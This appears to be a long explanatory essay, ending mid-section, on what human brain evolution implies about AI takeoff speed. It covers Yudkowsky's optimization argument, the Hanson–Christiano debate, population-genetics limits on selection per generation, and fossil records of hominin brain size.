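# What human brain evolution implies about how much optimization produces large jumps in intelligence

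## The argument from human evolution

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived roughly six to seven million years ago. Since then the human line has acquired language, farming, science and spacecraft, while the chimpanzee line has acquired none of them. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat this history as evidence about machines. Their question goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine able to outdo every human at intellectual work could design still better machines, and so start an "intelligence explosion". Whether that would happen depends on how much a given amount of design work increases intelligence, which nobody has a theory to calculate. Human evolution offers a rough measurement, because a process with no intelligence of its own turned an ape's brain into a human one in a few million years. This could mean that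 intelligence cannot be very hard to improve, or the result could depend on peculiarities of evolution that have little bearing on anything an engineer would build.

### Evolution and thought as optimizers

Natural selection works on inherited differences. Organisms copy their genes imperfectly, and sexual reproduction shuffles the copies into new combinations. Some of the resulting variants help organisms leave more offspring, and those variants become more common in the next generation. A variant does not spread any faster because it would be valuable in ten thousand years, in combination with others that do not exist yet.

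An optimizer is a process that searches among possible designs and keeps those that score better on some measure. For natural selection, the designs are genomes and the measure is reproductive success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described evolution as an optimizer in a 2008 essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, now on the site Read the Sequences. He judges an optimizer by how small a target it can hit in how large a space of possibilities. A working car is a very improbable arrangement of atoms, since rearranging them at random would almost certainly not produce a usable vehicle. Evolution and human planning both produce arrangements this unlikely to arise by chance. He grants that this description is approximate because neither evolution nor people pursue consistent goals.

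Natural selection is a far less powerful designer than the human brain. Yudkowsky says that selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can put together a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He attributes the difference to their origins. Natural selection began by accident and has improved very little since, except through sex, cells and DNA, which changed how selection itself operates. The human brain is a product of that long selection. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) adds the example of the freely rotating wheel, which is highly efficient but very rare in living things because few useful intermediate forms lead up to it. An engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work back from there.

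Most animal brains do not rank high on this scale either. A beaver builds dams but cannot work out how to build a hive, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. According to Yudkowsky, human brains differ because they produce a very wide range of things and because these products accumulate through speech and writing.

The argument about AI depends on this ranking. If a weak optimizer could turn an ape's brain into a human one, a stronger optimizer should be able to make comparable improvements more easily. Yudkowsky's version is that at each level of intelligence, further progress should be no harder for engineers than it was for natural selection, although selection started much earlier.

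### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six to seven million years ago.
2. The genetic and anatomical changes since then look small.
3. The gap between what the two species can do is vast.
4. Natural selection is a crude optimizer.
5. Therefore large gains in intelligence can come from little optimization.

Nobody in this debate contests the first premise, but the second is harder to establish than it looks. According to *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025), a post on the biology blog Sandwalk, comparable stretches of human and chimpanzee DNA are about 98.6% identical. That still leaves about 44 million differences, or about 22 million on each line of descent, though most mutations have no effect on survival. The percentage alone therefore can't settle the second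 premise, because the number of changes that mattered is unknown, though far smaller than the total.

Schoenemann, an anthropologist who works on brain evolution, reports that brain volume grew roughly threefold over some three million years, based on estimates from more than 150 fossil specimens. That is a large increase for an organ that uses so much energy. The change in layout looks small. Yudkowsky describes the human brain as much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, with a larger prefrontal cortex and an unknown number of minor adjustments. But he credits most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning the way the neurons process information, rather than to size. He argues that if a fourfold enlargement of the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to make a human, selection would probably have produced one much sooner, because the size of an organ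 can change quickly under strong selection.

The gap in the third premise is real, but it is a gap between species. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans communicate far better. Some of the credit for the Moon landing therefore belongs to population, language and writing, which leaves less for the individual brain. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, and how to divide the credit is one of the main points on which his critics challenge him.

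In the fifth step, "little optimization" could mean little time, few genetic changes, or little *optimization pressure*, which is the amount of selecting or searching that a design has undergone. For evolution, optimization pressure is the strength of selection summed over generations, so a short period of strong selection can equal a long period of weak selection. The argument needs the third meaning, but the dates show only that little time passed. In the *Read the Sequences* essay, Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection had applied roughly constant power to the human line. Five years later, he thought it almost certain that selection on intelligence had increased, perhaps by a lot, because the more hominids (members of the human line) did with their brains, the more their competition with one another depended on brains. If his later view is right, evolution may have done a great deal of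 optimization in a few million years.

He still holds a weaker claim, that the returns show no sign of falling off steeply. He allows 3.2 million years for the passage from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If each further improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. He also raises the obvious objection that these are three names on a fossil record and nobody has measured how much cognitive improvement lies between them. His answer relies on an overall impression of the skulls, tools and campfires, so it is only as reliable as that impression.

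"Returns" can mean *cognitive returns*, the problem-solving ability gained from a given addition of brain tissue, computation or selection, or *fitness returns*, the reproductive success gained from a given addition of ability or brain tissue. Natural selection depends only on fitness returns, while someone who builds machines wants to know about cognitive returns, and either can be large when the other is small. A hunter who already outwits every deer gains no offspring from being cleverer still. And if everyone prefers the wittiest available mate, a slight advantage in wit can greatly increase reproductive success. Yudkowsky accepts that, to the extent such sexual selection took place, the spread of a gene for intelligence is weaker evidence that the gene made anyone much better at solving problems.

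### Three conclusions

Writers draw at least three different conclusions from this material, and they are not equally easy to reach.

The most modest conclusion is that human-level intelligence is not very hard to find. It rests mainly on premises 1 and 4, that a crude search found it in limited time. It also assumes that the search was not extremely lucky. Our own existence can't rule out such luck, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if the same process failed on a billion others. Moreover, the last six or seven million years are evidence only about the step from an ape's brain to a human one. The ape's brain had already taken hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution, and Yudkowsky compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees share.

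Someone could accept all of that and still think progress is smooth, because a search could find human intelligence through a long series of equal steps, without any jump. The conclusion that *ability can jump when a design changes slightly* therefore also depends on premises 2 and 3, and on two further assumptions. The difference in ability must lie mostly in the brains, not in knowledge that people accumulated afterwards. Natural selection must also have favoured much the same abilities before the jump as during it. If selection had not previously favoured the skills that set humans apart, a sudden rise in those skills may show only that they had become advantageous. One clear case would be enough to prove that such jumps are possible, but expecting another in a different search also requires assuming again that the first was not a fluke.

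The conclusion that gets the most attention is that AI will have a *fast takeoff*, rising from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or less. Definitions vary, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days and moderate if it lasts months or years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would bring far faster growth than any in economic history.

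The argument for a fast takeoff applies evidence from human evolution to machines, which improve by a different method. Developers usually train a neural network by *gradient descent*, in which a computer works out how each of the network's adjustable numbers affects its error, then shifts all of them at once to reduce the error. Natural selection provides only one crude measure of a whole genome per lifetime. Gradient descent extracts far more guidance from each trial, which might make gains come sooner. It might equally lead through a different series of designs, with the jump in a different place or no jump at all. The argument supports a fast takeoff only if the jump carries over despite this difference. Large gains must also remain available above the human level, where evolution provides no example, and they must arrive quickly in calendar time, without long waits for new chips, data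 or experimental results.

Yudkowsky has a separate argument for this last part, and he calls the central step "folding". It can be shown on a graph with cumulative optimization on one axis and the resulting intelligence on the other. Natural selection optimized hominid brains from outside, and it did not work any better as hominids became smarter. An AI that redesigned itself would supply its own optimization. If each unit of optimization produces the same gain in intelligence, constant outside pressure produces linear growth, while optimization proportional to the intelligence already reached produces exponential growth. If returns diminish so steeply that each equal gain requires ten times as much optimization as the one before, progress becomes very slow even with folding. This is why he cares so much about whether hominid evolution shows diminishing returns. He expects a self-improving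 system either to stall early, because it is too weak to improve itself much, or to break through and accelerate. The *Read the Sequences* essay also warns that this is reasoning by analogy, which can support qualitative predictions at best.

### The debate since 2008

The economist Robin Hanson answered that essay within days, in June 2008, and he and Yudkowsky debated it at length on the blog Overcoming Bias that autumn. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson mainly disputed the link from the human case to a sudden takeover by one AI system. He argued that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had each raised growth rates by similar amounts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a new kind of optimizer matters more than every other kind of innovation. He also offered a different reason why humans had left chimpanzees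 so far behind. Useful genes hardly ever cross between species, so chimpanzees could not copy the human line's advances. Among humans, inventions spread through imitation and talk, so the first to have one rarely keeps the whole advantage. Yudkowsky replied that humans cannot adopt an improved cortical algorithm the way they can adopt a better tool.

In the same debate, Yudkowsky suggested how steady selection could produce a jump. Skill at modelling other individuals might have led to better self-modelling, then to language, then to politics, and then to stronger selection for outwitting rivals. He presented this as a guess because fossils do not show which change came first. In his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he defended the whole chain of argument, focusing mostly on the links from evolutionary history to cognitive returns and from those returns to a fast takeoff.

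Christiano later largely took over Hanson's side of the argument. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a jump in evolution does not imply a jump in AI, because evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology or shared knowledge, whereas AI developers will be aiming at usefulness all along. Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, called this the "changing selection pressures argument" and found it plausible but far from fully convincing, partly because researchers can overlook simple improvements too. The two camps are closer than their labels suggest, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

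Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the inference from human evolution to machine learning more directly. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly exceed what its training had been building up. Pope attributes the human version to culture, which let people pass on knowledge that would otherwise have been lost when they died. He argues that AI training has no comparable loss of learning that could be fixed to produce a similar jump. He thinks AI systems that do AI research or seek out their own training data could still cause a fast takeoff, but that evidence for or against one would have to come from AI development itself.

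## How much natural selection can change in a generation

To say whether human evolution took a little optimization or a lot, we need a measure of how much natural selection can do. It makes sense to measure this per generation, since selection acts only through some individuals leaving more offspring than others. Geneticists have calculated limits on how much selection can do in a generation since the 1950s. Their results differ by a factor of more than a thousand, partly because they count different things and partly because they disagree about how genes combine.

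### One cycle of selection

In each generation of a sexual species, mutation adds new genetic variants, in mammals at roughly one copying error per hundred million DNA bases. Recombination shuffles each parent's two sets of chromosomes, putting old and new variants into new combinations. Differences in survival and reproduction then slightly change how common each variant is, and the next generation starts from there.

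Nothing an animal learns changes the genes it passes on. Its life affects natural selection only through the number of offspring it has, which depends heavily on luck.

The same number also reflects the effects of thousands of genes at once. If a drought kills an animal with an excellent memory and poor kidneys, its copies of the variants behind both traits are lost. The memory variant's benefit shows only across many animals, after recombination has put it in bodies with good and bad kidneys. Even then the effect is faint. A variant that increases offspring by 3% raises an average of two children to 2.06, a difference nobody could detect by watching one family.

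### How a useful mutation spreads

The *selection coefficient*, written s, is the fractional reproductive advantage that a gene variant gives its bearers. If s = 0.03, carriers leave 1.03 times as many offspring as non-carriers. *Fixation* is the spread of a variant until every member of the population carries it. For a new mutation with a small advantage in a large population of N individuals, two approximations hold:

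- chance of reaching fixation ≈ 2s
- generations needed to reach fixation ≈ 2 ln(N)/s

A new mutation with a 3% advantage will probably die out, because it starts as a single copy. Its first carrier may die young or not pass it on, and the advantage only slightly reduces those risks. Suppose each copy leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, averaging 1 + s, where s is the advantage. Let π be the chance that a copy's line never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all the copies it leaves die out. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for random counts, then 1 − π = e^(−(1+s)π), and π is close to 2s when s is small.

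The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. It starts at about 1/N, when there is one carrier, and reaches about N when only one non-carrier is left. The ratio therefore grows by a factor of N², which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations.

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a 2007 essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky considers a mutation with a 3% fitness advantage in a population of 500,000. It has only a 6% chance of reaching fixation, meaning that it spreads to the whole population. If it does, this takes 875 generations, or almost 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. Yudkowsky considers 3% a large advantage for a single mutation. Population size has little effect on the time, since a population of 100,000 would still need 768 generations. The size of the advantage matters much more, and a 1% advantage in a population of a million takes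 2,763 generations.

A mutation that disappears can occur again, but the wait may be long. By the essay's estimate, a given mutation occurs about once in a hundred generations in a population of a million. With a 6% chance of spreading each time, it would need about 17 occurrences to succeed, or some 1,700 generations, which is longer than it then takes to spread. In a breeding population of 10,000, a common estimate for early humans, the wait would be about 170,000 generations, or most of the time since the split from chimpanzees. The supply of good mutations must therefore have limited human evolution too, except where many different mutations could bring the same benefit.

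The 2s rule is also inaccurate for very small advantages. A comment under *[SEQ RERUN] Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a later discussion thread on the essay, gives the fuller formula: (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)). With N = 10,000 and an advantage of one part in 10,000, the chance of fixation is still about 2s. With an advantage of one part in 100,000, it is about 0.006%, only slightly above the 0.005% for a mutation with no effect.

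### Mutations that depend on one another

Many genetic changes are useful only in combination with others. In Yudkowsky's example, a variant B raises fitness by 5%, but only in animals that also carry a variant A. When 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of fixation is 0.1%, compared with 10% if every animal had A. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common, and a variant C that needs both is unlikely to spread until B is common too.

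Yudkowsky extends the example to show how selection builds machinery that stops working when any part is missing. Suppose a new version of A, called A*, works only alongside B and C. Once A* has replaced A, losing any one of the three breaks the mechanism, even though every step was an improvement when it spread.

A great many independent improvements can spread at the same time, because recombination brings them together in the same descendants. Stronger selection can make each improvement spread faster and let more independent ones spread at once, but an improvement that depends on another must still come after it.

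This limits how many dependent steps a new design can contain. Six to seven million years is about 250,000 generations, if a generation lasted around 25 years. At 1,000 generations per step, the round figure in the Read the Sequences essay, there was time for about 250 dependent steps in a row. This estimate is rough, because a mutation can begin to spread before everyone has the one it depends on, and steps with small advantages take much longer than 1,000 generations. Still, it supports Yudkowsky's explanation that a human brain looks so much like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, even if selection on brains intensified, because there was time for many adjustments in parallel but not for a complicated new organ.

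### Limits on the total

In 1957, J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, proposed a limit on how many improvements can spread at once. For a new variant to replace an old one, carriers of the old one must die or fail to breed, and the species has to make up the loss with surplus offspring. Haldane called this loss the cost of natural selection and found that it hardly depends on how strong the selection is.

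A simple case shows why. When a fraction p of the population carries the new variant, selection removes about s(1 − p) of the population in that generation, and p rises by about sp(1 − p). The loss per unit increase in p is therefore 1/p, whatever the value of s, because weaker selection kills fewer individuals per generation but takes proportionally longer. The total loss from a starting frequency p₀ to fixation is −ln p₀ times the population size.

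Haldane estimated that in animals with two copies of each gene, replacing one gene variant with another typically requires selective deaths equal to about 30 times the number of individuals in a generation. If selection can remove a tenth of each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations. *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population* (Kimura 1995) restates the result that beneficial substitutions in mammals, including humans, cannot happen much faster than this. That rate allows about 830 beneficial substitutions on the human line since the split from chimpanzees, but about 22 million DNA differences have accumulated. In 1968, the Japanese population geneticist Motoo Kimura used a similar mismatch to argue that most genetic differences between species are neither beneficial nor harmful.

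The mathematician William Feller objected that the true cost of selection might be much lower than Haldane estimated, because Haldane had neglected how selection changes population size. In *Natural selection and gene substitution* (1969), Kimura and Crow considered the objection but kept Haldane's formula as a rough guide.

Kimura had already converted the cost into information in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. If a variant starts at frequency p₀, making it universal adds −log₂ p₀ bits. Since the cost is −ln p₀, the information gained per generation is the cost per generation divided by ln 2. Kimura used a cost of 0.199 per generation, which gives about 0.29 bits. He derived this cost from a hypothesis that evolution keeps the total burden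 of harmful and outdated genes as low as possible, rather than measuring it. He estimated that animal evolution had accumulated about 100 million bits since the Cambrian period began, 500 million years ago.

An estimate based on the number of children per couple gives a similar limit. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky reasoned that if two parents have sixteen children and only two survive to breed, selection has cut the possibilities by a factor of eight, or three bits. With four children it is one bit, which he took as the limit per generation for mammals. Removing harmful mutations uses up the same selection, so he calculated that a mammal could maintain at most about 100 million meaningful DNA bases, or 25 megabytes. But his own simulation did not match this prediction, and Wei Dai, who rewrote the program, found that a population could maintain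 far more. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation but still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

His simulated animals reproduced sexually, and sex greatly speeds up adaptation in some models. David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist, described one in 1999. Each genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation and the less fit half dies. The population gains about one good bit per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of √G with recombination.

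The square root comes from the spread among individuals. A random genome has about G/2 good bits, give or take about √G/2. Keeping only the better half of the population raises the average by a large part of that spread. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genes, which restores most of the spread, so the next generation can make a similar gain. A single death can remove many bad bits at once, whereas Haldane had in effect counted separate deaths for each one. With G at 100 million, the gain could reach 10,000 bits per generation.

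In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), Robert Worden, a researcher at University College London, calls this model irrelevant to any living species. He had published his own limit in 1995, which is about log₂(n/2) bits per generation for a species with n offspring per pair, with or without sex. Worden counts only information that shows in bodies and behaviour. A species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed has gained one bit, however much its DNA has changed. His main objection to MacKay is that the effects of genes don't simply add up. All the enzymes in a chain of reactions have to work, and an eye with one crucial part wrong may not see at all.

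Worden gives the example of a trait that needs 40 bits of new design and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages, each worth four bits and a 2% advantage. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, so the whole trait takes 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. But Worden has the stages spread one after another, which is necessary only if each depends on the one before. Recombination could let ten independent improvements spread together in about the time of one. Fitness is more like a product than a sum, but this doesn't help his argument much, because ten gains of 2% come to 22% when multiplied and 20% when added. His objection is strong for mechanisms that fail when one part is wrong, but weak for traits such as height or brain size, where many small effects accumulate.

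*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proved a more general limit. It measures, in bits, the difference between the outcomes evolution would produce with selection and without it. If selection fixes n particular DNA bases that would otherwise be random, it has added 2n bits. The information gained in one generation is at most kNC, where N is the population size, k is 2 when selection acts on both parents, and C measures how unequally individuals reproduce because of their genes. The limits of Kimura and Worden lack the factor N, which makes them thousands of times stricter for a population of early human size.

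The difference comes from chance. Suppose one individual carries a new mutation. If nobody else breeds, the mutation takes over in a single generation, but this uses the most selection possible for each bit gained. A mutation with only a slight advantage mostly drifts at random, and selection just makes it a little more likely to spread through the whole population. This weak selection can be up to N times as efficient, where N is the population size. The earlier models left chance out, so they covered only the inefficient kind of selection.

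Hledík and colleagues also simulated a population of 40 individuals in which 1,000 genes each had a small effect on one trait. Selection on any one gene was so weak that the gene's frequency looked nearly random. Yet the trait as a whole ended up far from where it would have been by chance alone, a difference of 88 bits. Studies of human genomes commonly find traits like this, which depend on many genes of small effect.

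Even the unit of measurement is unsettled. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes another, "reproductive information", which is closely related to the standard measure when a population has the mix of types expected from selection.

### What the limits allow in 250,000 generations

Applied to the human line since the split from chimpanzees, these calculations give very different totals.

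| Basis of the limit | Rate | Total over 250,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane's cost of selection | 1 substitution per 300 generations | about 830 substitutions |
| Kimura's cost of 0.199 | 0.29 bits per generation | about 72,000 bits |
| One-bit limit for mammals | 1 bit per generation | 250,000 bits |
| Hledík and colleagues, example values | up to 600 bits per generation | up to 150 million bits |
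| MacKay's model, G = 100 million | up to 10,000 bits per generation | all 100 million bits, long before the end |

In bytes, the range is 9 kilobytes to about 19 megabytes. The figure of 600 bits per generation assumes a population of 10,000 and C = 0.03. Hledík and colleagues chose those values to illustrate how fast information could accumulate, and they think it unlikely that it accumulated that fast. Some selection must have been strong, and therefore inefficient. Selection that changed direction would have undone earlier gains, and mutation erodes the information that selection has built up. The true figure is probably well below this upper limit, but nobody knows how far below.

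The choice of limit changes what one can conclude about the brain. Worden supposes, for illustration, that a tenth of all new information went into the nervous system, which gives at most 10 million bits over the 100 million generations of animal evolution. The human brain's rapid growth took up less than 1% of that time, so he concludes that it added very little new design and mostly more of the same circuits. (He counts the last two million years as 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long; 80,000 is closer.) If a tenth of the new information since the split went into the brain, the one-bit limit would allow 25,000 bits. The limit from Hledík and colleagues would allow 15 million, more than Worden allows for the whole history of animal brains. The shortage of time therefore doesn't establish that little changed in the human brain, and that claim needs evidence from brains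 and genomes.

The same work weakens one of Yudkowsky's arguments about returns. He reasons that if each new improvement to hominid brains had added much less fitness than the last, the improvements would soon have been too slight to reach fixation, and brain evolution would have nearly stopped. It didn't stop, so he infers that the returns on each mutation can't have fallen far. This holds for mutations that have to spread one at a time from a single copy. But selection can also slightly shift the frequencies of thousands of existing variants, even when each one's advantage is too small to matter alone, so a trait can keep changing while each gene contributes very little.

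### The selection needed to triple a brain

Nobody knows how many bits separate a human brain from an ape's, so these limits are hard to test. Brain size is easier to work with, because plant and animal breeders have a formula for how a measurable trait responds to selection. The breeder's equation is

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is how far the average of the parents exceeds the average of their whole generation. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that parents reliably pass on. R, the change in the average from one generation to the next, is h² times S. If the animals that breed have brains 10 cm³ larger than the average for their generation and heritability is one half, their offspring's brains will be 5 cm³ larger than that average.

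We can apply this to Schoenemann's figure of a roughly threefold increase in brain size over some three million years, or 120,000 generations at 25 years each. We also assume that the standard deviation of brain size, the typical spread around the average, stays at 10% of the average, and that heritability is one half. These are round values chosen for the calculation.

1. Because the spread grows with the brain, the sum is easiest in logarithms. A tripling is ln 3, or about 1.10, and one standard deviation is about 0.10, so the average has to move by about 11 standard deviations.
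2. Spread over 120,000 generations, R is about 0.00009 standard deviations per generation.
3. Dividing by a heritability of one half gives S of about 0.0002 standard deviations.

In a species with 500 cm³ brains, the parents of each generation would need brains only about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre larger than average. Selection could achieve this if the individual with the smallest brain out of every 20,000 or so died or failed to breed. Halving the heritability would double the required selection, to about one individual in 11,000. The average pressure looks small under any plausible inputs.

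The bound from Hledík and colleagues gives a similar result in bits. In a population of 10,000, steady selection just strong enough to triple the brain's size could have added at most about 60 bits over the whole period. Making an organ bigger takes very little information compared with specifying its wiring. If the important changes in human brains were in their organization, brain size is a poor guide to how much selection was involved.

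Steady selection of 0.1 standard deviations per generation would have tripled brain size in about 220 generations, or 5,500 years, if enough genetic variation remained. Our ancestors took more than 500 times as long. Larger brains must have had disadvantages, or brought too little benefit for much of that time.

The same average over millions of years could result from weak, steady selection or from strong selection that kept changing direction. Suppose selection pushed brain size up by 0.1 standard deviations in 50.1% of generations and down by the same amount in the other 49.9%. The average would again be 0.0002 standard deviations per generation. But producing each shift by removing the individuals with the smallest or largest brains would mean removing about one individual in 22 every generation, roughly a thousand times as many as in the steady case.

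Selection can also be strong without changing the average. In a 1954 survey reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990), Haldane used measurements of several species to compare the fitness of the best-adapted type with that of the whole population. The differences ranged from almost nothing to about 12%, and in every case selection was removing individuals at both extremes. If selection acted on brain size in the same way, it could have removed many individuals every generation while the average stayed the same.

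The evolution of one trait can also slow the evolution of another. Haldane gives the example of *Hipparion*, an extinct relative of the horse. At any one time, a species of *Hipparion* might have advanced teeth or advanced legs, but not both. A variant that enlarged the brain could have spread slowly, or not at all, because of its effects on the rest of the body. One death in 20,000 is therefore the least selection that could have tripled the brain's size, and the real amount could have been far greater.

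## How fast the human brain grew, and why

Very weak selection could have tripled the size of the human brain in three million years if the selection had never changed direction. Fossils show that the growth was uneven, and researchers disagree about what drove it. The cause matters to the argument about AI because Yudkowsky infers from the growth that human ancestors' brains were becoming better organized as well as larger. Brains could also have grown because food became easier to get, or because thinking became more useful.

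### The fossil record

Anthropologists estimate the brain size of fossil specimens from endocranial volume, the volume inside the skull. The averages below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023).

| Species | Approximate date (years ago) | Average volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 ml | 1 |
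| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (early African *H. erectus*) | 1.6 million | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 or earlier–40,000 | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | before 10,000 | 1,499 ml | 29 |
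| *Homo sapiens*, today | – | 1,330 ml | over 500 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 | 512 ml | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 | 426 ml | 1 |

The earliest known members of the human line had slightly smaller brains than today's chimpanzees, whose brains average 405 ml. Three million years later, *Australopithecus* brains were only about 20% larger. Most of the growth came in the last two million years.

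A human brain today is therefore about 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky's figure of four is too high for living people, though late Ice Age humans come close at 3.7. A fourfold increase is about right if we start from the earliest hominids instead of chimpanzees. None of his arguments depends on the difference.

*Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* had brains barely larger than an ape's when other hominids had brains more than twice as big. Tattersall and colleagues would remove both from the genus *Homo*. *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026), which compares 225 living primates with 16 fossil groups, reports that brain and body size are closely linked in *Homo*, so the two species' small bodies may partly explain their small brains. A small brain was still enough to survive in some places 100,000 years ago.

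### Steady growth or jumps

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls and averages their brain sizes over periods of 100,000 years. Brain size hardly changed between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago. It then grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed level until about 700,000 years ago, and grew again until near the end of the last ice age.

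Gingerich's long-term rate is 0.00011 standard deviations per generation, close to the 0.00009 needed to triple the brain in three million years. He also compares every pair of dates and extrapolates down to a single generation, to estimate that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation. If so, nearly all of these changes cancelled out, as they would if selection were strong but kept changing direction. However, some of the 0.15 is probably sampling error, because his series averages fewer than three skulls per date, and two samples that small from the same population would differ even if nothing had evolved.

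Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, asked whether brains grew within species or only from one species to the next. They split the age of each of 285 skulls into the average age of its species and the skull's difference from that average. They tested which of these predicted brain size, after allowing for body mass and how closely the species were related. They ran each test 1,000 times with different family trees, dates, body masses and species labels, to reflect uncertainty about all four.

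Later skulls had larger brains than earlier skulls of the same species. There was no additional trend over time between species, and the number of times a lineage had split did not predict brain size. Brain size also increased faster within later species, most of all in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) likewise found that the increase in brain size relative to body size sped up, although its best model performed only slightly better than one with acceleration but no overall direction.

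Tattersall and colleagues disagree, finding that most increases in brain size coincided with the arrival of a new species. East African skulls show no consistent growth between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago, and then *Homo heidelbergensis* appears with a much larger brain. The clearest growth within a species is in *Homo erectus* on Java, but even that trend is weaker if the latest Javan skulls belong to a separate species.

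Much of this dispute is about where one species ends and the next begins. If researchers put two successive species under one name, a jump between them looks like growth within a species. If they divide one slowly changing species into several, steady growth looks like a series of jumps. Püschel and colleagues tried several classifications and got the same result, but Tattersall and colleagues think the fossils include more species than anyone recognizes.

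Missing data are another weakness. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no body mass estimate, so Püschel and colleagues drew one at random from the range known for the species, matching period and region where they had enough fossils. If bodies grew over a species' lifetime, this method could make some of the resulting brain growth look like growth relative to the body. But the result held when they filled the gaps another way.

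Even a clear jump in brain size could have been gradual, because each of Gingerich's 100,000-year periods covers about 4,000 generations. Fairly strong, steady selection would need far fewer to triple brain size. Researchers therefore can't tell from fossils whether a jump came from a burst of rapid selection or from several thousand generations of moderate selection.

### Whether selection favoured larger brains

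Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, question whether selection steadily favored larger brains. They measured 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls, grouped them by date and species, and compared six statistical models of change. A random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go in either direction, fit the main change in braincase shape much better than a steady trend did. For overall braincase size, a model with no lasting change fit best. They suggest that selection had kept skulls within limits, and that meat-eating and cooking loosened those limits.

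Hubbe and Harvati's evidence against selection for larger brains is weak. Their analysis has six groups in the line leading to modern humans, which gives only five steps. The comparison also penalizes the trend model for having an extra parameter, and without the penalty that model would have fit the main shape changes better. They acknowledge both problems. Selection that keeps changing direction can also produce the pattern of a random walk.

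Chance alone probably could not have tripled the brain's size. Over t generations, random drift typically moves a trait's average by √(h²t/N) standard deviations, where h² is heritability and N is the breeding population. With a heritability of one half, 120,000 generations and a population of 10,000, the typical drift is about 2.4 standard deviations, but a tripling takes about 11. A population of 1,000 would typically drift by nearly 8, so chance could have produced the tripling only if the population stayed very small and there was no selection against larger brains, which use more energy.

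### A possible recent decline

Brains may have shrunk since the late Ice Age. In Tattersall and colleagues' figures, the average falls from 1,499 to 1,330 ml, or 11%. (They give 12.7%, which is the drop as a share of today's average.) But 29 fossil skulls are a small sample, and because men have larger brains than women on average, a surplus of men among them would look like shrinkage. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated a decline to about 3,000 years ago. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline.

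If the decline is real, its cause is uncertain. Tattersall and colleagues think that language brought a new way of thinking in symbols, which got better results with less brain tissue. On this view, an improvement in how the brain worked made it smaller, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky thinks happened during most of human evolution.

### The equilibrium argument

Yudkowsky's argument starts from how much energy the brain uses, which is about 20% of the body's total. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, uses a cost of 313 megajoules per kilogram of brain per year, compared with 30 for ordinary body tissue. At that rate, a brain of 1.3 kg needs about 270 kilocalories a day. The argument then runs:

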